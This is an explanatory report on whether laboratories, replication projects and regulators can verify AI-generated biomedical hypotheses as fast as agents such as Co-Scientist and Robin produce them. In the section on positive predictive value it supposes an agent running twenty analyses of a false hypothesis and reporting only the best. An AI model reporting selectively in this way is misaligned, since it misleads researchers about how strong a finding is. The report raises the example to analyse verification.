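# Can humans verify AI-generated biomedical findings as fast as AI produces them?

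## How a biomedical finding is checked, and how long each check takes

AI systems now do much of the desk work of biomedical research. They read the literature, propose hypotheses, analyse data, design molecules and draft papers, often in hours or days. Some are research agents, which are language models that take a research goal and a set of tools, then plan and carry out many steps by themselves. AI systems produce findings, meaning any claims about biology or medicine that someone offers as true, whether or not anyone has tested them.

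Testing a biomedical finding takes longer than generating one with AI. Verification covers any check that could show a finding to be wrong. These checks form a rough sequence, from rerunning someone's code, which can take as little as an afternoon, to a large clinical trial, which takes about three years. Few findings go through every check, and most are never tested in patients. The order also varies, and researchers usually do their bench experiments before they submit a paper to a journal. Whether people can keep up with AI depends heavily on which checks a finding needs.

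### Checks on paper and at the bench

The quickest check is reproduction, in which a second analyst reruns the original code on the same data and compares the results. If the authors have shared everything in working order, this takes minutes to days and requires little beyond the analyst's time, but rebuilding missing steps can take weeks. These times are rough estimates, as are those for bench work below. A rerun exposes bugs, misread columns and numbers that could not have come from the data. It will not catch a fault in the data themselves, such as swapped labels on two sets of samples, because the code will return the same wrong answer. A rerun also doesn't show how many other analyses the authors tried before they kept this one.

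Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by other researchers before a journal publishes it, usually without repeating the work. Reviewers are mostly unpaid, so peer review mainly takes time, not money. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* (Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Ramirez Torres, 2026) analysed 7.76 million articles and found that the median time from submission to acceptance was between 90 and 118 days, depending on the sex of the authors. The medians hardly changed between 2003 and 2024. Times vary far more between journals than between years. Rogue Scholar's *Hold On Hope* found that cell biology medians in 2025 ranged from 41 days at *Cells* to 327 at *Nature Cell Biology*. Some journals shorten their figures by rejecting a paper and counting from the new submission date when it is resubmitted. These times include the authors' revisions,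 so they don't show how many hours anyone spent reading the paper.

A good reviewer notices a missing control, a sample too small for the claim, or a conclusion that goes beyond the results. But reviewers judge a text and cannot see what happened in the laboratory. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) cites an experiment in which blinded reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT-written abstracts for genuine ones. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, points out that peer review developed around human contributors, who could be questioned and sanctioned, unlike AI agents.

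Researchers then have to test the finding in a wet lab, a laboratory that runs experiments on physical things such as cells, proteins and chemicals. A simple assay, or standard measurement, of whether a protein binds its target may take days if the lab already has the protein. An experiment that needs a new genetically altered cell line can take months. Costs can range from hundreds of dollars to many thousands. These tests show whether the effect occurs in real material, which rereading cannot show. The effect could still be specific to one laboratory's batch of cells, and it might not occur in a whole body.

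Replication addresses that last doubt. A team, ideally a different one, repeats the study with new data to see whether the result recurs. This takes at least as long as the original experiment, plus the time to obtain the materials and work out what the first team did, so it takes months at best and often years. Replication catches flukes and results that depend on local conditions, but it misses a design mistake if both teams use the same design. An early example from genetics shows how many findings can fail this check. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases that researchers had studied three or more times, of which only six replicated consistently. Projects in cancer biology and in Brazil have since measured replication rates for laboratory experiments.

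### Animals, patients and the regulator

A finding about a treatment needs further testing in animals, where researchers learn what dose of the compound has an effect and what dose does harm. Unlike a dish of cells, an animal has a liver, an immune system and a blood supply, so these studies can reveal poisoning or poor absorption that an assay would miss. They are less reliable for predicting whether the drug will help people, because an animal's version of a disease often only resembles the human one.

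Human trials follow in three phases. Broadly, Phase 1 tests safety, Phase 2 tests for early signs of benefit, and Phase 3 tests for benefit in large groups. In *Drug Development*, a report for the US health department, Sertkaya and Berger (2024) estimated averages for each stage across all disease areas.

| Stage | Duration | Patients per trial | Cost per drug (2018 dollars) | Share that moves on |
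|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical work, including animals | 31.2 months | none | $11.8 million | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 months | 51 | $7.1 million | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 months | 235 | $20.9 million | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 months | 630 | $89.3 million | 65.5% |
| Review by the FDA, the US drug regulator | 16.2 months | none | $2.6 million | 88.3% |

The non-clinical row includes the early search for a target and work to improve the molecule, as well as animal tests. Much of the underlying data is old, some of it from the 1990s, but the pass rates are still instructive. Multiplied together, they give a candidate an 8.5% chance of reaching the market, or 4.1% in cancer. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate, and it is usually the first test of whether the biological idea behind the drug is correct in patients. The costs add up to about $132 million for a drug that passes every stage. Sertkaya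 and Berger put the average per approved drug at about $845 million after including failures and the cost of tying up capital for so long.

Trials can miss rare side effects because they enroll too few people. If a side effect affects one patient in a thousand, the chance of seeing it even once among the 51 people in an average Phase 1 trial is about 5%. Among the 630 in an average Phase 3 trial, the chance is still under 50%, even if all of them take the drug. Phase 3 trials are good, however, at distinguishing a real average benefit from chance and from the effects of doctors' and patients' hopes, provided that they assign treatments at random and hide who got which.

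FDA reviewers then examine the evidence the company submits. They can find a flawed analysis or demand more data, but they do not ordinarily run their own trials, so they will usually miss a harm that is too rare or too slow to appear in the company's trials. The 16.2 months include the time the company takes to answer questions. The fee has risen since the estimate, to $4.6 million for an application with clinical data in fiscal 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page.

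Companies overlap the stages, starting Phase 2 on average some 17 months after Phase 1 began, so the total is shorter than the sum of the stages. Clinical development took 8.9 years from end to end in 2024 and 10 years in 2025, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by an executive of the research company IQVIA. The time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) shows that idle gaps between trials grew by three months. That part of the delay is organisational, and better planning might recover it, but planning would not shorten the time a patient has to take a drug before anyone can see whether it works.

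### Why a computer can check a proof but not a cell

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check AI output within seconds. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every statement has one exact meaning and every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. It needs nothing from the outside world, because the file contains the assumptions, the theorem and the whole argument. Since the program rejects bad proofs, an AI system can produce ten thousand of them before a good one without reducing the good one's value.

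Even after the question of whether the theorem is true has been settled, someone must confirm that the formal statement is the one the mathematicians meant, and someone has to understand the result. In Google DeepMind's July 2026 essay *Conjecture Machines*, Thang Luong, who leads the company's work on a proof-writing agent, warns of "proof indigestion", in which breakthroughs arrive faster than people can review them.

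The facts needed to check a claim that blocking a certain enzyme stops a tumour cell from dividing may not be in any paper or database. They then have to come from an experiment on cells. A technician has to thaw the cells, grow enough of them, block the enzyme in some and not in others, wait, and count. Many common human cell lines divide about once a day, so growing one million cells into a hundred million takes about a week before the experiment can begin. A faster computer does not shorten that week. Kamitani and Shirakawa use information theory to give the general reason. Information about the thing under study enters through the primary data, and later steps, such as building a better model, sharpening a figure or having a second AI grade the first, can preserve or lose that information but cannot add to it.

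Google DeepMind bases its argument about science policy on this contrast. It borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation, and argues that agents have made conjectures abundant and easy to produce, while refutation is still slow and depends on physical work and institutions. It says this gap is widening in most disciplines. It recommends public money for experimental facilities, access to those facilities for researchers with computational predictions to test, and automated laboratories. It concedes that automated laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot and cannot make cells grow faster.

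One might object that the company has a commercial interest in this view, since it makes some of the agents that are supposed to flood the laboratories, and that the essay contains no measurement of the gap. Ryan Cory-Wright of Imperial College London reaches much the same conclusion in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, also without measuring the gap. The durations in the table above are better evidence, and nothing in them suggests that the system could absorb a sudden tenfold increase in candidates.

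### The backlog

A backlog is the set of findings or hypotheses that nobody has tested yet. Suppose an agent gives a laboratory 100 hypotheses a week and the laboratory can test five. The backlog grows by 95 a week and reaches 4,940 after 52 weeks. If the agent then stopped producing hypotheses, the laboratory would need 19 years to clear the backlog. If the laboratory had tested ten a week from the start, the backlog would still have reached 4,680 by the end of the first year.

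The numbers are invented, but any large mismatch between the two rates behaves this way. Most of the hypotheses will never be tested. That is harmless in itself, since scientists have always had more ideas than they could test. It does harm if people start to treat untested hypotheses as established, or if the few good ones go unnoticed. Which five the laboratory picks and how much anyone should trust a positive result therefore matter more than the length of the queue.

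### How much a positive result is worth

The second of these has a precise answer, at least in a simple model. It needs three numbers. The prior probability is the chance that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it. Power is the chance that the test comes out positive if the hypothesis is true. The false-positive rate is the chance that it comes out positive anyway if the hypothesis is false. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of positive results that are true:

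PPV = (power × prior) ÷ (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

If the laboratory tests 260 hypotheses in a year and the prior is 10%, 26 of them are true. With a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, both conventional targets, the tests detect about 21 of the true hypotheses, and about 12 of the 234 false ones come out positive by chance. About 21 of the 33 positives are therefore true, a PPV of 64%.

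If the prior is 1% instead, between two and three hypotheses are true, and the tests detect about two of them. Some 257 are false and produce 13 false positives. Only two of the 15 positives are real, so the PPV is 14%. The staff, assay and statistics are the same as before, and the PPV is lower only because fewer of the hypotheses are true.

Ioannidis (2005) made this reasoning famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, which writes the formula with the odds of truth instead of the probability. One of his corollaries, which bears directly on AI, is that a field's findings are less likely to be true the more relationships it tests and the less it selects them beforehand. His example was a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. A result that just reaches significance makes a variant roughly twelve times as likely to affect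 the risk, but the chance that it does is still only about one in a thousand. By contrast, he estimated that a positive finding from a well-run randomised trial has about an 85% chance of being true if the treatment had even odds of working beforehand, after some allowance for bias.

If a second independent test with the same error rates also comes out positive, the PPV rises from 14% to about 72%, because the 14% becomes the new prior. For the imaginary laboratory, this means retesting 15 positives, which takes three weeks out of 52, a short time for such a large gain. Each round also misses a fifth of the true hypotheses that reach it. Moonesinghe and colleagues worked out the general case and set conditions for it. The repeat studies need enough power, and researchers have to report failures as well as successes, because one success in ten attempts means little if the other nine go unreported.

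Two runs of the same AI model on the same data set may agree because they share a blind spot, so they are not necessarily independent checks. Kamitani and Shirakawa show that correlated successes of this kind add up to far less evidence than their number suggests. The 5% false-positive rate also assumes one analysis, planned in advance. If an agent tries twenty independent analyses of a false hypothesis and reports the best, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and even with a prior of 10% the PPV falls to about 15%. Rerunning the reported analysis would not reveal these problems. Kamitani and Shirakawa propose a negative control that would, by running the whole procedure, selection included, on data where the effect cannot be present and counting how often it still produces a convincing result.

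Goodman and Greenland (2007) dispute how Ioannidis used the formula. In a reply with the same main title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, they found a degree of circularity in his proof and objected that his model gives even strong studies too little weight as evidence, though they agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect. The model is crude in that it treats every hypothesis as either true or false and counts an overwhelming result and a marginal one as the same "positive". But the dispute is over which numbers to put into the formula, and a lower prior gives a lower PPV whatever the other numbers are.

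Making findings easier to generate could well lower the prior. A team that can run only five experiments will choose them carefully and never test its tenth-best idea, whereas an agent writes up its hundredth-best idea as fluently as its best. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe the limiting case, in which false findings look convincing as often as true ones. Looking convincing is then no evidence that a finding is true, and the share of true findings among the convincing ones equals the prior, which in the example is one in ten or one in a hundred. That is about the right level of trust for AI output that has passed no test except reading well.

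The same system might also raise the prior, if it ranks hypotheses well. Suppose again that 1% of the agent's 100 weekly hypotheses are true, but that the top five have a 10% chance each. If the laboratory tests only those five, it returns to the 64% figure. The ranking would have to place half of all the true hypotheses in the top 5% of the list, which is demanding but not absurd. Google DeepMind itself warns that agents tuned for caution drift towards safe, known ideas. A ranking can score well by favouring ideas that are already nearly established, and a high prior obtained that way is less useful than it looks.

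Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies succeeded in Phase 1 over the latest three years, substantially more than comparable programmes without AI. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well. This evidence is early, the sample is small, and most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule against a known target. Since Phase 1 is mainly a test of safety, the most likely explanation is that AI has helped these companies make safer molecules. Better guesses about which biological mechanisms matter in disease should raise Phase 2 success rates, but no such improvement has appeared so far.

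## Replication projects in cancer biology and in Brazil: how reliable and how slow checking was without AI

Biomedical findings often failed to replicate long before AI systems produced them. Drug companies had a commercial reason to check published findings. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that Bayer replicated 25% of the promising studies it tried to repeat and Amgen 11%. The companies released very little about which studies failed or how they tested them, so outsiders could not examine the failures. Two later projects openly repeated experiments, one from prominent cancer papers and the other from a broad sample of Brazilian research. Their results are a fairer standard for AI output than perfect reliability.

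### The cancer project: 50 experiments out of 193

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology ran from 2013 to 2020. Its organisers, the Center for Open Science and the company Science Exchange, chose the most cited and most read papers from 2010 to 2012, leaving out those that reported only genomics, proteomics or other high-throughput work. This left 53 papers, 35 of them from the Nature family of journals. The organisers picked 193 experiments from the 53 papers, mostly ones that supported the main conclusions. The journal eLife had outside experts review each protocol and analysis plan before the laboratory work began, a format called a Registered Report. It also asked the reviewers of the finished studies to ignore whether the original result had held up.

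The team completed only 50 of the 193 experiments, from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) explain what happened to the other 143 in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. The team dropped 83 after exchanges with the original authors, and another 23 stopped before the journal had accepted a protocol. Of the 87 experiments with an accepted protocol, the team never started 11 and left 26 unfinished.

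None of the 193 experiments was described in enough published detail for the team to repeat it without asking the original authors. For 32% of the experiments, the authors gave no help or did not reply. The team needed the original data to work out how many animals or samples to use, but for 68% of the experiments it obtained none. In one case the authors agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but the institutions had still not finished the legal agreement more than a year later, so the team built its own plasmid.

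Other problems appeared only once laboratory work began. Two-thirds of the protocols that laboratories started needed changes, and the laboratories could make all the changes in just 41% of those cases. One brain tumour experiment required at least 80% of the cells to carry an added gene. The laboratory tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions but never reached 80%. It gave up as costs rose, without testing the original claim. The team also stopped some workable experiments to save money for others that were further along. Nobody knows whether the 50 completed experiments were easier or harder to replicate than the ones the project dropped.

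### The Brazilian project: three common methods

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which started in 2018, avoided some of these problems by choosing simpler experiments. Its coordinators sampled articles by Brazilian researchers from 1998 to 2017, regardless of subject or fame, and limited the project to three widely used methods. The MTT assay uses a colour change to estimate how many cells in a dish are alive. RT-PCR measures how active a gene is. The elevated plus maze tests anxiety in rats and mice by how willingly they venture onto exposed walkways. The coordinators took the first statistically significant comparison in each article and kept it only if laboratories could buy all the materials and repeat it for less than about $1,300.

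The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative planned to repeat 20 experiments for each of three methods, with three laboratories repeating each experiment, for a total of 180 replications. The laboratories worked from a protocol that did not identify the original article or its results. In the end, 56 laboratories carried out 143 replications of 56 experiments. A committee that had not seen the results then excluded 53 of the replications, most often because a laboratory had departed from the protocol or had counted samples as independent when they were not. That left 90 valid replications of 45 experiments. In 2019, Amaral, Neves and colleagues wrote in *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* that they expected results in 2021, but the results came out in 2025, after pandemic closures and late deliveries of reagents.

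The Brazilian project also had to correct its own results. The first version of its report, *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2025), gave success rates of 15% to 45% from 96 valid replications. When the coordinators later discussed each experiment with the laboratories, they found compilation errors that their earlier check had missed and corrected the data for 26 replications. The revised range is 20% to 44%, which Ovenden gives in *What a 7-Year Replication Project Says About Your Lab* (2026).

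### Why the success rate depends on the test

Both teams reported a range because there is no agreed definition of a successful replication. Several of their tests use a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data. Others use a prediction interval, a wider range within which the result of a new experiment should fall. The cancer figures below cover the 97 effects that the original papers reported as positive and gave numerical results for.

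| What counts as success | Cancer (97 effects) | Brazil (45 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Replication is statistically significant, in the original direction | 43% | 20% |
| Replication result lies in the original's confidence interval | 43% | 29% |
| Original result lies in the replication's confidence interval | 18% | not used |
| Replication result lies in the original's prediction interval | 58% | not used |
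| Original result lies in the replications' prediction interval | not used | 44% (of 39) |
| Original and replication data are significant when combined | 62% | not used |
| At least half of the separate replications are significant | not used | 22% |
| At least half of the laboratories judged it a success | not used | 42% |
| Overall | 40% passed at least three of five | 27% passed at least half |

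The tests can disagree about the same replication. Suppose the original experiment found an effect of 3.0, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 5.5, and a larger replication finds 1.0, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.8. The replication is significant because its interval excludes zero, and its effect lies inside the original's interval. But the original effect lies well outside the replication's narrower interval. The replication would pass four of the cancer project's five tests, although its effect is two-thirds smaller than the original.

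A small, imprecise original study therefore passes some of these tests more easily, because its intervals are so wide that almost any replication will fall inside them. When the data are combined, an exaggerated original result can make the combined result significant. Testing the replication alone for significance can miss a real effect if the replication is small. Small replications don't explain the cancer results, however, because about 87% should have been significant if they had been consistent with the originals, twice the actual share. Low power is more of a concern in Brazil, where measurements varied more than planned, especially in RT-PCR. But among the 35 experiments that still had enough power, only 26% were significant in the original direction.

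Effect sizes are easier to interpret than pass rates. In the cancer project, the median effect fell 85%, from 2.96 standard deviations in the original experiments to 0.43 in the replications. In Brazil, the median difference between the two groups fell from 80% to 8%. Some shrinkage was inevitable, because selecting positive results also selects lucky overestimates, but a drop this large means that the original numbers were a poor guide to what another laboratory would see. The direction of the effects was more reliable, at least in the cancer project, where 79% of positive effects had the same direction in the replication, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

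When repeated, 12% of cancer findings from animal experiments were significant in the original direction, compared with 54% of those from other experiments. Errington and colleagues attribute the difference to smaller effects in the original animal studies rather than to the use of animals. Findings of no effect held up more often than positive ones (80% compared with 40%), but only 15 findings of no effect were tested.

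All these findings already had experimental support and had passed peer review, so it is fair to compare them with AI findings that have at least one positive laboratory result, but not with untested AI hypotheses.

### Does a failed replication show that the original was wrong?

Scientists whose work fails to replicate often object that the second laboratory lacked some skill or used slightly different materials. They may be right, since no replication is exact. When the first five cancer replications appeared, *Making sense of replications* (Nosek and Errington, 2017) pointed out that someone has to decide what counts as repeating a method and what counts as the same result.

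The cancer team tried to settle these questions before anyone knew the outcome. One replication tested whether certain cancer drugs kill cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone tumour. The team could not get all the original cell lines, so it proposed others, and the reviewers did not object. After the replication found no significant effect, reviewers suggested that the different cells explained the result. They also criticised the timing of one experiment, although the original study had used the same timing. The team acknowledged in the paper that the cells might matter, but refused to call the result "inconclusive" until someone had tested that explanation.

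Errington and colleagues found no consistent sign that replications went better when the original authors shared their materials and answered questions well, as would be expected if missing skill or materials were the main cause of failure. Their sample was too small to rule out a modest influence. They also cite a psychology project in which experts and original authors helped revise disputed protocols, but the findings replicated no better than before.

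The Brazilian project has more direct evidence, because most of its experiments were repeated in several laboratories. If ordinary differences between laboratories explained all the mismatches, the original result should differ from the replications about as much as the replications differ from each other. It typically differed by about 20% more. The gap was clearest for the maze, and for the other two methods it could have been chance. The replications also varied a good deal among themselves, and 95% of them departed from the protocol. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Something about the published results made them hard to repeat, perhaps selective publication, and laboratories also have trouble repeating an experiment the same way.

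A single failed replication is still useful evidence, but it doesn't refute a finding. With the error rates from the previous section, one failure would lower a finding's chance of being true from 64% to about 27%. Errington and colleagues write that their project gave a definitive understanding of "precisely zero" of the original findings. In Brazil, a failure may not bear on an article's main claim, because the first significant comparison was sometimes a preliminary experiment or a low dose.

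Who was right matters less to people deciding which findings to build on. An effect that appears in one laboratory but not in another is a poor basis for a drug programme, even if it is real under some unknown condition.

### About six experiments a year

The cancer project completed 50 experiments in about eight years, or roughly six a year. The Brazilian project validated 45 in seven years, which is also about six a year, or 13 a year if each valid replication is counted separately. Together they checked 95 experiments, slightly fewer than the 100 hypotheses that the imaginary agent in the previous section produces in a week.

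The cancer project spent about $53,000 per experiment. Ovenden puts the cost of the whole Brazilian project at about $240,000, or about $5,300 per validated experiment. The Brazilian coordinators deliberately picked cheap experiments, and the total probably leaves out most of the salaries of the university staff who did the work.

Cancer replication studies took an average of 197 weeks from choosing the paper to having the results accepted. Laboratory work took 90 of those weeks, design 30, protocol review 19, preparation 12, analysis and writing 24, and final review 22. If software wrote protocols and papers instantly and reviewers replied the same day, a study would be at most 95 weeks shorter and would still take nearly two years. More laboratories could run more experiments per year by working in parallel, but would do little to shorten each study.

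These figures overstate the delay for a team testing its own AI agent's idea, because the team already has the protocol and materials and doesn't have to persuade other researchers to share them. The figures are a better guide to independent checking, where an outside laboratory starts from a published paper.

### What funders are paying for

Funding for replication has been scarce. No national funder offered replication grants until the Dutch Research Council did so ten years ago, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* (Moher, 2024) surveyed 1,630 researchers, and 83% thought it was harder to get funding to reproduce a study than to do a new one. Only 7% of those invited gave usable answers, so the sample may overrepresent researchers who care most about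 the issue.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a small replication programme in 2024. Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* welcomed it but criticised two of its limits. Funding was capped at $50,000 per study, slightly less than the average cost in the cancer project, and the programme was apparently open only to researchers who wanted their own work repeated. *R3PEATS Program* (2026), a set of slides for NIH's advisory council, summarised the results of the agency's earlier efforts, which included eight replication projects completed by one contract laboratory.

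NIH's *R3PEATS* (2026), the much bigger proposal that the slides supported, asked for $161.7 million over five years, including $74.4 million for four replication centres. The centres would plan in the first year, start experiments in the second, and define success for each experiment in advance. At the cancer project's cost per experiment, $74.4 million would pay for about 1,400 replications. The actual number would probably be lower, since prices have risen and the centres would have other duties. It would still be a huge increase, but the imaginary agent would produce 1,400 hypotheses in 14 weeks.

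The council voted in May 2026 to defer the plan, as Neely reported in *NIH Council of Councils Discusses Emerging Priorities* (2026). According to FABBS's *NIH Council of Councils Holds Spring Meeting* (2026), members worried that the plan would concentrate replication in a few institutions and make NIH the judge of which findings are strong. A revised version was on the agenda for another vote in September.

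NIH has meanwhile taken cheaper steps. In May it awarded prizes for replication ideas, and in September it launched Linked Discoveries (2026), an experimental tool that shows how a paper relates to others on the same subject. The tool may help readers notice conflicting results, but it doesn't repeat any experiments. Reason's *The NIH plan to strengthen 'replication and reproducibility' will not check anything* (2026) similarly criticizes NIH's wider plan.

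None of these projects or programmes has measured how often AI-generated findings in general replicate. The cancer and Brazilian papers all predate today's research agents. NIH lists testing machine-learning models on new data as a possible job for its proposed centres, but a comparable replication rate would require independent laboratories to repeat a random sample of AI-generated findings. Individual successes are a weaker guide because the people who publish them choose which ones to show. Agents also often start from the published literature, so some of their hypotheses will rest on human findings that would not replicate.

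## Co-Scientist and Robin: hypotheses from AI agents tested in the laboratory

On 19 May 2026, Nature published papers on two AI systems whose hypotheses researchers had tested in the laboratory. Google's Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses. Robin, from FutureHouse, a non-profit AI laboratory in San Francisco, also analyses experimental results and uses them to propose the next experiments. Preprints of both papers came out in 2025. The main tests concerned leukaemia, liver scarring, the spread of antibiotic resistance and a common cause of blindness. The results show that such systems can produce hypotheses that hold up in a first experiment, but not how often they do, because the developers took part in the tests and chose which ones to present.

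### How Co-Scientist ranks its own ideas

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a research goal in ordinary language, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a certain disease. A supervisor agent breaks the goal into steps and coordinates six specialised agents, all built on the company's Gemini model. The generation agent proposes hypotheses based on the literature. The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps limit repetition. The reflection agent criticises each hypothesis much as a peer reviewer would, assessing whether it is correct, well argued and new.

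The ranking agent then runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses two at a time in simulated debates and picking the better one. The evolution agent refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses, and the system ranks the new versions too. Finally, the meta-review agent looks for lessons in the debates, uses them to improve the other agents' work, and writes a research proposal.

The tournament uses a version of the Elo ratings familiar from chess. In the standard formula, the chance that a hypothesis rated A beats one rated B is:

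P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should therefore beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. If it loses, its rating falls more than it would after a loss to an equally rated hypothesis. But the judge is a language model, so a high rating means only that the model tends to pick that hypothesis over others. If the model is biased toward familiar ideas, extra rounds will make the ranking more stable without making it more accurate.

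Google DeepMind says that Co-Scientist uses most of its computing power to verify hypotheses, mainly by checking their claims against papers and databases. These checks can catch an idea that contradicts known facts, but they can't show whether an untested drug works.

### Leukaemia and liver scarring

The leukaemia test was a search for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. In the 2025 version of the work, cancer specialists chose five drugs from a shortlist of 30, and three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. Co-Scientist also proposed candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia. The most promising was KIRA6, a laboratory compound that is not an approved medicine.

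One of the three successful drugs was binimetinib, a melanoma treatment. A small trial published in 2019 had already tested it in people with acute myeloid leukaemia, and few responded.

The liver test compared Co-Scientist with a human expert, Gary Peltz of Stanford University. It concerned liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue after long-term damage. Peltz asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering gene sequence, might contribute to fibrosis. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three types of protein (HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4). Peltz reviewed the literature himself and picked two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

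Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested both sets on organoids, tiny clusters of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. A fluorescent label marked the cells that produce collagen, the main material of scars. On day 13 of growth, the team added TGFβ, a protein that triggers scarring, either alone or with a drug, and then measured the fluorescence for up to two and a half weeks.

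Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets, HDACs and BRD4, prevented the scarring without poisoning the cells. The HDAC inhibitor was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, which also reduced TGFβ-induced changes in DNA packaging by 91%. Three different BRD4 inhibitors prevented the scarring too. The drug against the third target, DNMT1, was toxic and didn't reduce scarring. Neither of the drugs for Peltz's targets worked.

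Google DeepMind adds that both successful picks promoted the regeneration of liver cells. The evidence is stronger for vorinostat than for the BRD4 drugs. The increase in cell count with the BRD4 drugs was not statistically significant, although stained samples did show more liver tissue.

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's two did, but five targets are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better. If exactly two of the five work and both are equally good at choosing, both working targets would still be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

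Peltz may not have been wrong to choose EZH2. He picked it partly because drugs against it had reduced liver fibrosis in two types of mouse experiment. The organoid results conflict with those findings, and nobody knows which model better predicts how patients will respond. Guan and colleagues built their organoids because they consider the animal models poor. They may be right, but the comparison between Peltz's choices and the AI's depends on it.

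The design also favours drugs that prevent scarring. The researchers added the drugs at the same time as the protein that causes scarring, whereas most patients already have scars when they see a doctor. A drug that stops new scar tissue from forming could still be valuable, but the experiment doesn't show that it would remove existing scars.

The BRD4 idea was not new. Researchers at the Salk Institute reported in 2015 that JQ1, one of the three BRD4 drugs in the liver test, reduced liver fibrosis in mice. Co-Scientist did useful work in picking a good idea out of a large literature, but success with an idea that animal experiments already supported is weaker evidence of how the system would do with new ones.

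### An answer that only one laboratory knew

The antibiotic resistance test differed because the answer was already known. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade studying certain pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can spread resistance. The team wanted to know how these pieces get into many different species, and found that they take tails from viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria a virus can enter, so a piece of DNA that can use several kinds of tail can reach several species.

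The team had not yet published this finding when Penadés asked Co-Scientist the question. Two days later he had a ranked list of five explanations, and the first was the one his team had confirmed. He emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, explain that they used a solved but unpublished problem because validating an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades. The confirming experiments had already been done, so checking the AI's top hypothesis took only as long as reading it. However, this method works only for questions that someone has already answered, and few of those answers are entirely absent from the literature.

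The material that Co-Scientist received included part of this answer. A 2023 paper by Penadés's team had shown that these pieces of DNA steal virus tails. At the time, the researchers thought that the DNA could use only tails from viruses infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has said that everything was already published, "but in different bits", and that the system put the bits together. It may have succeeded partly because it didn't assume, as the researchers had, that the tails had to come from the same cell.

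The two days and most of a decade are therefore not directly comparable, because the decade includes experiments, many of which the team would still have had to do if it had received the hypothesis on the first day. Google DeepMind argues that the insight would have saved Penadés's team years, and it probably would have saved some by letting the team skip a number of dead ends. But the team would also have had four other explanations to consider and no proof that the first was right.

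The commentary *ay ay ay ai* counts six research directions in the published version rather than five. It also quotes Penadés as saying that the other four hypotheses all made sense, including one that his laboratory had never thought of and is now working on. That hypothesis will be a harder test than the first, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it.

### Robin and a glaucoma drug

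Robin starts with the name of a disease. In the main test this was dry age-related macular degeneration, a gradual loss of central vision with few treatments. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Nature paper, describes three specialised agents. Crow writes short literature reviews, Falcon writes longer ones, and Finch analyses data.

Robin first wrote general questions about the disease, and Crow answered them. Robin then used 151 papers to propose ten possible causes of the disease, each with a laboratory assay that could test drugs against it. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina. These cells swallow the worn-out tips of the eye's light-sensing cells (phagocytosis), and they do it less well in people with the disease. Robin proposed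 looking for drugs that would make them swallow more.

After reviewing about 400 more papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs or other compounds. Falcon wrote a report on each, and Robin ranked them in a second tournament. It compared a random 300 of the 435 possible pairs, so each candidate was in about 20 comparisons. It then estimated each candidate's strength from its wins and losses, using a statistical model closely related to Elo ratings.

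Human researchers then grew a standard line of human retinal cells until they covered the bottom of the dish, and let them mature for another seven days. They added a drug and, an hour later, particles that glow once a cell has swallowed and begun to digest them. After three more hours, they measured the glow with a flow cytometer, a machine that measures cells one at a time. Robin had suggested using fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the researchers used ready-made particles of *E. coli* bacteria because they were easier to get. A drug that helps retinal cells swallow these particles may therefore not help them clear the fragments of light-sensing cells found in the eye.

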